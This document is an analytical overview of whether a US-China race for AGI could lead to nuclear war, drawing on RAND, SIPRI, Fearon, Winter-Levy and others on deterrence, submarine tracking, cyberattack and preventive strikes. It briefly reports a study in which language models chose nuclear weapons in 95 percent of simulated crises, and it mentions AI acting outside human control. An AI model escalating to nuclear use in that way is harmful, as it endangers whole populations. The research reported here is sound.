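# Could an AGI race lead to nuclear war? Published analyses and scenarios compared

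## What is the fear, and what does it assume?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and both governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national power. Since about 2023, researchers in think tanks and universities, forecasters, and some people from the AI industry have asked whether this competition could lead to nuclear war. They fear that human leaders who see a rival pulling ahead in AI, or find their own country ahead, could take a nuclear risk they would otherwise avoid.

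The fear rests on a belief that the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage over its rivals. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". In the strongest version of the belief, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence then gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on every other state. Some of those states have nuclear weapons and can destroy the cities of anyone who tries. To be decisive against them too, the lead would have to include some way around their weapons, which is how an AGI race becomes a nuclear issue.

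### The sequence, premise by premise

The feared sequence runs like this:

1. One state comes close to AI that would give it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A nuclear-armed rival notices.
3. The rival's leaders believe that the AI will disarm or subjugate them.
4. They judge that acting now is better than waiting.
5. Their action, or the reply to it, leads to nuclear use.

The first of these need not be true if leaders believe it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly discusses the gap between what AI can do and what leaders think it can do. In it, Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the Rideout paper, argues that decision-makers' expectations about the pace of progress matter more for stability than the actual pace.

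Progress in AI is harder to notice than missiles were. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, points out in the same collection that there are no launchers to count, because AI progress sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters. A rival may miss a real breakthrough, in which case the sequence stops, or may think it sees one that has not happened.

The third premise combines two fears. One is that AI could disarm a state, leaving it unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Whether AI could do this is largely a technical question. The other is that a state might fall far behind economically or be politically subverted while its missiles remain intact. A government that can still destroy its rival's cities can refuse the worst demands, so falling behind alone gives it less reason for a desperate act than disarmament would.

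A frightened government will attack only if it prefers acting to waiting. The usual explanation for why it might is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. But the rival has other options, such as stealing the technology, copying it or bargaining. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to use it better than the Americans. In that case, an attack would destroy the technology they hoped to copy.

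The last premise needs its own argument, because sabotage in a data centre would not necessarily lead to a nuclear explosion. Recent wars give some reason to doubt that it would. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers the same year, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These cases show that leaders can tolerate attacks on their nuclear forces, but they are weaker evidence of what leaders would do if they thought they were about to lose those forces for good.

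The sequence requires all five steps, so modest doubts about each make the whole much less likely. If each step has a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has about a 3 percent chance. Raising each step to 80 percent brings the total to about 33 percent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and most of the disagreement in this field is about which of them is low.

### Mutual vulnerability and the second strike

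Understanding the fear requires knowing what has restrained nuclear powers so far. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each came to hold enough weapons to destroy the other's cities even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could win by striking first. This mutual vulnerability is what most strategists mean by nuclear deterrence between great powers.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war mainly by letting a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He considers this more important than the enormous increase in the power of bombs. His example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon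 compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which size and strength decide, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stake may outbid the stronger one. So deterrence makes conquest very unlikely, but nuclear war remains possible, and the danger rises with the importance of what the two sides are fighting over.

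All of this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Some weapons must survive, which is why states hide them in submarines, move them on trucks and spread them among hardened silos. Someone with the authority to order a launch must also survive, along with the communications needed to pass on the order. The surviving weapons must then get past the attacker's defences. To be deterred, a potential attacker must believe all this beforehand.

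A disarming first strike destroys or disables an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. It has to be close to perfect, because an attacker that destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads would still leave 30.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses "strategic stability" to mean a condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so that war comes only if somebody deliberately chooses it. Stability weakens when a government doubts its second strike, meaning its ability to retaliate after being attacked. If it thinks its submarines or mobile launchers have become easy to track, it may feel that it must use them before it loses them.

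### The three arsenals

The current estimates come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

| State | Military stockpile | Deployed | In storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,930 |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 2,604 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 586 |

*Estimated nuclear warheads, January 2026. "Deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The figures leave out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.*

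The American and Russian numbers have become harder to check. New START, the last treaty under which the two countries exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

China's number has a different weakness. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also estimate about 620 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, but the two estimates share authors, so one doesn't independently confirm the other. They can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be about a quarter of the US or Russian stockpile by SIPRI's count.

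How a state keeps its warheads matters as much as how many it has. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is thought to store the great majority of its warheads apart from their launchers. It is therefore the most vulnerable of the three powers to a first strike, and it is also the closest competitor to the United States in AI. Russia has the largest stockpile but is well behind in AI. Arguments about how "a nuclear rival" would behave often fit China much better than Russia, or the reverse.

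### Four routes to nuclear use

Writers on AI often confuse preemptive and preventive attacks. A preemptive attack is force used because an enemy attack seems about to begin. A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Mueller draws the same distinction and adds that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Israel's air strikes at the start of the 1967 war are the standard example of preemption, and its bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 is the standard example of prevention. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher in the same collection, warns that a state might feel an overwhelming imperative to strike before a rival completed AI that could neutralise its deterrent. He calls this "preemptive war", though by the usual definitions it is preventive. The difference matters because a state considering a preventive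 attack has months or years to reconsider, while one considering a preemptive attack may have only minutes.

The route to nuclear war that has drawn the most attention begins with a preventive attack on AI facilities. The state that is behind in the race uses malware, sabotage or missiles to disable its rival's data centres, chip plants or power supplies. The rival retaliates, the exchange widens into a conventional war, and the losing side uses nuclear weapons, though nobody intended this at the outset. The same kind of attack is central to "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), the proposal that rivals deter any bid for sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it.

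A state that is falling behind might instead turn to nuclear weapons. It could threaten to use them unless the leading state stops, explode one as a warning, or strike targets that conventional weapons cannot reach. A state would have to be far more desperate to do any of this than to attempt sabotage, because the leading state could still retaliate in full. For China, it would also be hard to reconcile with declared policy. Kristensen and Korda note that in November 2025 China reaffirmed its long-standing pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. No one knows how much that pledge would matter to leaders who expected subjugation.

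Panic in a crisis could lead to nuclear war even if neither side planned to stop the other's AI programme. Suppose the United States and China confront each other over Taiwan, and Chinese commanders already suspect that American AI can find their submarines and mobile launchers. They may fear losing these weapons if they wait. American leaders, guessing at that fear, have their own reason to strike first, which adds to the alarm on both sides. A false belief about AI would have the same effect as a true one. This is preemption in the strict sense, and the race contributes by weakening confidence, before the crisis, that nuclear forces would survive an attack.

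Finally, the country leading in AI might launch a disarming strike because it believes its advantage is real but temporary. This could happen even if its rival noticed and feared nothing. It depends on whether advanced AI could make such a strike work, and on whether the country's leaders would trust it to.

Fearon thinks that a premeditated first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its prospects, because nobody could test the plan in advance and few political gains would justify the risk. He expects more danger from mutual fear in an intense crisis. That ranking of the two routes seems right, though it depends on leaders understanding how uncertain their tools are. Brundage gives a reason to worry about the period before they understand this. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and channels for talking to each other, whereas AI could change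 the strategic position within weeks or months.

### Race and automation

People often confuse this fear with the fear that governments will let AI systems decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The two have different causes. A race could push a president into nuclear war even if humans made every launch decision, and a faulty automated warning system could start a war between states that were not racing.

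*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026) argues that humans are the ones to worry about. It takes issue with studies such as one from King's College London, in which language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The article argues that no government is likely to let a model make that decision. Its main reason is that politicians do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. It adds that there are no data from real nuclear wars to train on, and that an adversary could manipulate the system's inputs. It also notes that American law calls for a human in the loop, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep launch authority with people. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

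That last item is weak evidence because a military is unlikely to publicize its most secret project. The political argument is stronger and fits what outside analysts can observe. Kristensen and Korda report that many nuclear command systems now use AI, but analysts assume they use it mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

AI Frontiers then lists three ways in which AI makes human leaders likelier to start a nuclear war.

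- Arms racing comes first, because policymakers treat the contest as winner-takes-all. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but few leaders would accept 16 percent of a rival's AI capability.
- Miscalculation follows from the difficulty of measuring AI. Americans in the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that did not exist, and aircraft and missiles are much easier to count than the abilities of a model.
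- Speed shortens deliberation. AI-guided hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut the time for deciding on a response from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

Only the arms race depends directly on competition for AGI, while misjudgement and lost time would make any crisis worse. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. If he is right, the two fears are linked, because a race that weakens that confidence would also make states more tempted to automate recklessly. He presents this as theory and says the evidence to test it does not yet exist.

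### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has fought a war over AGI, so researchers have no past cases to count. They have approached the question in five other ways.

Theoretical work examines which conditions make an attack attractive. For example, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) builds a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. Such work can expose a missing premise and draw on the history of states that considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme. It cannot estimate how probable war is, and the analogy fails if AI differs from nuclear technology in a way that changes whether an attack is attractive.

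Formal models represent the race as a game with players, choices and payoffs. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after the game in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but these include payoffs that the modeler chooses, and no one knows how bad a Chinese or American leader would consider losing the race to be.

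Policy proposals such as MAIM and the Rideout strategy are useful because they make explicit who should threaten, protect or reassure whom, and why that would change the other side's choice. But they are arguments for a course of action, and a proposal's coherence is not evidence that governments would behave as it requires.

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, tells the story of an AI race between the United States and China as a series of dated events. A narrative scenario like this has to show how each event leads to the next, which can reveal steps that an abstract argument skips. It can also seem more convincing than it should, because each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told.

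In exercises, people play officials facing a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on a series set around the arrival of AGI. Exercises bring out options and misunderstandings that a lone analyst would miss. But the designers choose the crisis, the groups are small, and players don't face the real consequences of ordering a strike.

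## Could advanced AI destroy a rival's ability to retaliate?

A state can no longer retaliate if an attacker destroys its nuclear weapons, stops anyone from ordering their launch, or shoots down any that are launched. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, divided the problem this way in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They discussed each part in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. An attacker could combine these methods, using missile defence to intercept weapons that survive a first strike.

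### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. The submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally run into each other. To find them, an AI system would have to combine faint evidence from sonar, sensors that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and satellite radar that may detect a slight wake on the surface. It would then have to track every submarine at once until the attacking weapons arrived, because a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

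The defending navy can jam the enemy's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, inside their own sensor networks. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, passes on a suggestion that the great powers could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

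An attacker would probably need years to fill the oceans with sensors and underwater drones, and its rivals would see it happening. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. However, between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, but the Soviet navy was slow to address one of its most serious weaknesses.

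Mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some of Russia's and China's missiles, look more exposed. Satellites and aircraft already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade are publicly available for training an image classifier. The system would not need to find exact positions, because in most unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the area around a suspected launcher with nuclear warheads. Narrowing that area would reduce the number of warheads needed per target.

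AI could produce results fastest in the search for mobile missile launchers, because the attacker might need only better software to analyze data it already has. The rival might not notice the improvement. If it did, it could respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster, or moving at night and under cloud. In a crisis, it could also target the attacker's satellites. A government could do much of this sooner than it could build a submarine, but it would first have to know that these measures were needed.

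### Disabling command and control

An attacker might try to block launch orders instead of attacking the weapons. AI would have to break into the networks that connect leaders, warning sensors and launch crews, remain undetected, and disable enough of them at a chosen moment. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, so knowing their location is of little use to an attacker.

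Winter-Levy regards cyberattack as the most plausible way for AI to weaken a second strike, and the hardest to assess. Fearon proposes a stricter version of an existing defence, the air gap, which physically disconnects a system from outside networks. For orders that must still travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. If the codes are truly random and the crews use each one only once, no amount of computing power can break them. A spy could still steal the tables, and an enemy could jam the signal.

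A successful cyberattack would probably give the attacker only hours or days to find and destroy the weapons before the defender repaired or bypassed the damage. Preparing the attack would take much longer and require continuous access to some of the best-protected networks in the world. A defender that discovered the intrusion might mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Silencing a country's leadership may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but Geist and Lohn report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that Soviet leaders seem to have rejected the fully automatic version. The version they chose passed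 launch authority to field commanders and kept a human in the loop.

### Intercepting the survivors

A missile defence system has less than 30 minutes to detect the launches, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys and intercept the warheads. AI could improve the tracking and sorting, and might help engineers design lighter interceptors. But the sorting software would have to be trained on data about rivals' decoys, and rivals can disguise their missile tests to mislead it.

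An attacker would need years to build missile defenses, and a rival could watch the construction and respond. According to Winter-Levy, the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A rival can counter such a system with decoys, which often cost much less than interceptors, or with hypersonic missiles that change course in flight.

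A rival could also retaliate without missiles. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear devices, which an enemy might smuggle in and hide in advance. Russia is already developing another alternative, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and destroy a coastal target. It appeared on Russian television in November 2015, apparently on purpose. Russia developed it partly because it was worried about American missile defence, well before anyone was racing to AGI.

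### Fearon's argument

Fearon uses these countermeasures to argue more generally that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. He argues that a state would need a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape retaliation, and he expects neither unless AI also makes it possible to control people's minds.

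Fearon compares much of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. One person proposes that AGI will hack the command network, another replies that the network can be isolated, and the first then proposes that AGI will brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to this, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five most urgent problems in such a world. He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do, because if people can assume any capability, no policy can be safe and there is little left to discuss.

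Randomness is one limit on how well an AI could predict a rival's moves. A general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private cannot reveal the choice beforehand, however clever the observer. The toss might be predictable in principle, but the observer lacks the necessary measurements. Launcher crews can choose their routes the same way, and a manoeuvring missile can vary its path.

The most important limit in his argument is that nobody can rehearse destroying another country's submarines, trucks, bombers and silos all at once. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that have to work together the first time. Air traffic control is also very complex, but its operators run it every day and learn from failures. An AI system could simulate the attack and estimate its probability of success, but nobody could check the simulation's assumptions against a real case.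 A more intelligent system might make better assumptions, but the president would still have trouble telling whether it had.

This objection is strong but incomplete, because a navy can test its tracking in peacetime by sending ships to check whether the submarines are where the software predicts. Years of correct predictions would justify some confidence, but they would not show how the submarines would behave in a war or whether the rival has kept some of its countermeasures secret. Lin (2025) points out in *More Data Is Not the Answer* that the defender has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can try out hiding methods on them, while the attacker has to guess what those methods are.

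### Why a richer state still could not dictate terms

Fearon argues that if nuclear forces survive, even enormous AI-driven growth would give a country limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a large economy could pay for an army big enough to conquer a neighbour. But in the auction he describes, a nuclear-armed state that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding by raising the risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons.

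As an illustration of the auction, suppose both governments rate the harm of nuclear war at 100. The weaker one rates the loss of its regime at 60, so it would accept up to a 60 percent risk of war to avoid that loss. The stronger one rates the benefit of removing that regime at 2, so it should give up once the risk passes 2 percent. Making the stronger country's economy ten times larger would not change either percentage.

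In Fearon's North Korean example, Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States cares about removing him. American superiority hasn't even persuaded him to stop building nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but very little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about.

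Nuclear deterrence protects only what a government would risk nuclear war to keep. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a state that won the AI race to do much better in proxy wars, which nuclear powers have generally fought without nuclear threats. If China won, they argue, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. A country that lost the race would then have less influence abroad but could still defend itself. A leader who understood this would have less reason to risk nuclear war.

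### Can more computing reveal every target?

The claim that some of these problems may be too hard for any computer comes mainly from Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is about sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of where everything is. Lin explains the two parts of Geist's argument.

Sensor data may be wrong because instruments fail and enemies plant false signals. Analysts need a theory of which sources to trust before they can decide which reports to discount, and collecting more reports of doubtful quality doesn't give them one.

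The other part comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Many arrangements of real launchers and decoys could produce the same set of sensor readings. More readings rule some arrangements out, but the system has to check them against one another and against the data it already has. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than any realistic increase in computing power. A calculation that would eventually identify every target may therefore take too long to be useful in a strike.

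Lin, who admires the book, identifies two ways around this. Such results describe the worst case, and the situations commanders actually face may be easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer quickly when it cannot find an exact one.

Both are good reasons to expect AI to help in ordinary battles, but they apply less to a disarming strike. The defender has every reason to use decoys to create the worst case for the search, and an approximate answer that misses one submarine may be a disaster. But Geist's mathematics doesn't show that finding a particular country's few dozen launchers is intractable, because a small force with predictable habits could be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. Winter-Levy accepts that finding everything is extremely difficult but does not call it computationally impossible.

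Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. In a 2019 essay he co-wrote for War on the Rocks, he suggested that deception might be the most valuable military use of AI. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of a "fog of war machine" with the MAIM proposal's view that superintelligence could make a disarming strike possible.

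In January 2026, RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a broader assessment that Geist co-wrote. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treat hiding against finding as one of four contests that AI could alter, along with quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which leaves decisions to subordinates. The advice to invest in deception fits Geist's view that hiders have a lot to gain. But the advice concerns warfare in general, and an army can benefit from decoys without hiding as completely as a nuclear deterrent must.

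### The arithmetic of sixty launchers

Suppose a country has 60 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the attacker has about a 55 percent chance (0.99^60) of destroying all 60, and would still face about a 45 percent risk of retaliation.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 60 survives | None of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|
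| 95% | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 55% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 82% |

*Chance of complete success if every attack succeeds or fails independently.*

To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 60 launchers, the attacker could fail only about once in 6,000 attempts. Missile defence lowers this requirement. If each surviving launcher fires one warhead and the defence stops 80 percent of warheads, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 55 to 89 percent. The same defence would do little against a surviving submarine with 100 warheads, because about 20 would get through.

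All these figures assume that the launchers' fates are independent, but an attack on the command network could stop them all from firing at once. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of disabling the network, and doing so kept every surviving launcher from firing until the attacker could destroy it, the chance of escaping retaliation would rise to about 95 percent. That is 0.9 plus a tenth of the 0.55 chance of destroying all 60 launchers in one strike. The odds against each launcher would then matter little. An attacker with only a 90 percent chance against each one would have a 0.2 percent chance of destroying all 60 in one strike, but would still escape retaliation about 90 percent of the time under the same assumptions about the network attack.

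To solve this problem, the defender would need separate networks, or crews with standing orders to fire if they lost contact, rather than more launchers. Such orders would make disabling the network useless to the attacker, and the chance of success would return to 55 percent.

Failures can also be correlated on the attacker's side. Suppose one tracking program guides every strike, with a 99 percent chance that it works and all 60 launchers are destroyed, and a 1 percent chance that a new type of decoy fools it and all 60 survive. Each launcher still has a 1 percent chance of survival, and the average number of survivors is still 0.6. But the chance of complete success is now 99 percent, and failure means retaliation by the entire force. An attacker would need to know whether the program's chance of failure is really 1 percent or closer to 20, and Fearon thinks nobody could establish this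 kind of number in advance.

### The case that AI weakens deterrence

People have been trying to use AI against hidden missiles for decades. In the late 1980s, an American research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, aimed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn describe the project in their account of three workshops RAND held in 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040.

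The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could upset strategic stability, but they disagreed about how. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a leading machine-learning researcher, thought it could not, because people can fool nearly any learning system with inputs designed to deceive it.

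Geist and Lohn concluded that a system for tracking launchers could be destabilising even if it only seemed to work, and that one that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. They set superintelligence aside because they reasoned that it would either save or destroy humanity, making nuclear strategy a minor matter. This leaves out a superintelligence that obeys one government, which is the possibility at the centre of today's fear.

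Goldstein and Salib start from a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They don't rule this out, but they note that nuclear weapons are old, simple devices that nobody can hack directly, and that physics limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries through rough water. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI could destroy a rival's ability to retaliate, and that the answer matters more than who reaches AGI first.

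Like Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that a disarming strike would remain extremely hard, that it could not be tested, and that even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. But they pay more attention to speed. They think the danger depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within months, there might be a dangerous period before the weaker state had its decoys ready. In that case, they expect the technical obstacles to shrink much more than the time needed to test systems, rewrite military plans and win political approval.

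Pimpale (2026) challenges Fearon's conclusion most directly in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming strikes have been impossible mainly because they cost too much. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the leading state's military hardware costs by a factor of ten while its rival still paid the old price. The leader could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, swarms of underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads. He estimates that such an attack would kill tens of thousands of people, few enough that leaders might be willing to order it.

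If the leader's costs fall far enough, it can buy more sensors, which would address the objection that a rival can counter each new one with a cheap decoy. Pimpale supports the forecast of falling costs with the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. They devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development, and another 21 to 22 percent to administration and sales. Nearly all of that is office work that AI might do.

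Even if AI eliminated both categories completely, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the tenfold saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly, materials and launch operations. Pimpale expects some savings there, because design and testing make up most of the price of many components, but he gives no total.

His missile defence example has a similar gap. It starts with a $10 million interceptor against a $1 million missile, and the defence gains the advantage when the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only make the two prices equal, and the attacker could still add decoys.

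Cheaper hardware does not provide the missing test either. A leader with ten times as many satellites would have much better information, but would still have to believe that the system had found every submarine and recognised every decoy. Pimpale has shown how a large and lasting AI lead could make a disarming strike affordable, but Fearon's argument still looks stronger on whether any government would trust such a strike to work. That argument would weaken if the lead lasted long enough for years of successful tracking to build confidence.

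### When partial success is enough to cause trouble

Fearon concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed than it is now, even if complete success remains out of reach. An attacker might expect much less damage from retaliation. Strategists disagree about how much this matters. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of Russian or Chinese warheads would be close to worthless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long been based on a different view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that believes in damage limitation has a reason to pursue AI-assisted targeting even if it never expects to destroy every warhead.

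Fearon expects the rival to respond effectively, at a pace that depends on politics and bureaucracy, but he accepts that the resulting arms race could create its own dangers. Such competition is already visible. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear powers investing in deterrence while cooperation fails, and its examples include the American "Golden Dome" missile defence plan.

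Russia's Sarmat missile is an example of how a countermeasure can make a crisis worse. According to Geist and Lohn, Moscow once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It then began to worry that the United States could find the mobile launchers, so it invested in the Sarmat, a new heavy silo-based missile. Because silos are fixed targets, Russian leaders may have to launch the Sarmat on warning of an attack, before they can be certain the warning is real.

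Other protective steps have similar drawbacks. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. Crews that avoid radio contact are harder to find but harder to call back. A government that fears the assassination of its leader may give more officers the power to launch. Goldstein and Salib think some states might go further and build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch.

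In a crisis, AI-assisted targeting could also make conventional weapons more threatening. A state might credibly threaten to destroy missile silos with precise conventional weapons even when a nuclear threat would not be believed. The owner of those silos would face the same choice between using its missiles and losing them. To reduce this kind of mutual fear, Fearon proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. Decoys and quieter submarines do that without adding much pressure to fire early. But launching on warning is usually quicker to arrange, so a frightened government may choose it instead.

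## When would a state attack a rival's AI programme, according to RAND?

Leaders could attack a rival's AI programme without knowing whether AI can disarm them, as long as they feared that it might and thought that force would help. RAND has studied this decision through its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which began in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe the initiative's key question as how the US government should respond to the possible emergence of AGI. They accept that the timing is uncertain but treat AGI as technically credible, because a government that assumed otherwise would have no ideas ready if AGI emerged.

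### Three of RAND's five problems

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd published a list of five national security problems that AGI could create. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers on demand. His definition of AGI includes superhuman ability, so it overlaps with what other writers call superintelligence.

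Three of the five problems relate to war between states. Of the remaining two, one is amateurs building dangerous weapons and the other is AI systems acting outside human control.

One case is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate with its own cyberattack. A nuclear-armed victim would still have its missiles, but a rival that learned of such a weapon could not easily tell whether it would also work against the networks that carry nuclear launch orders.

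AGI could also shift the balance of power gradually, as armies and economies absorb it. Mitre notes that in past military revolutions, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it. A country that expects this kind of change has little reason to attack, because it could tolerate coming second and put the same effort into catching up. If it expects a wonder weapon instead, it has reason to act before the weapon is ready. Leaders may have to decide whether to attack without knowing which kind of change to expect.

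The last is instability during the race. Mitre told the senators that beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether the first state to build it would gain a lasting advantage, could matter as much as the technology. He compared the danger to the miscalculations people feared in the Cold War.

### Four variables

Mitre's testimony names the danger of a preventive attack but doesn't explain when leaders would choose one. Burdette and Demelash take up that question. They ask how AGI would affect international politics if rapid progress continued, leaving aside whether it is technically possible. Their working paper appeared in May 2025, and RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the published version at some length in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. The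 RAND paper uses four variables to explain the decision to attack.

**The expected shift in power.** Leaders have more reason to attack if they expect the shift to be large, fast and lasting. According to the published version, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state to build it to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, the state that is behind has time to catch up. Scholars of preventive war have long thought that even a limited shift can provoke an attack if it takes a rival across an important military threshold, such as acquiring nuclear weapons.

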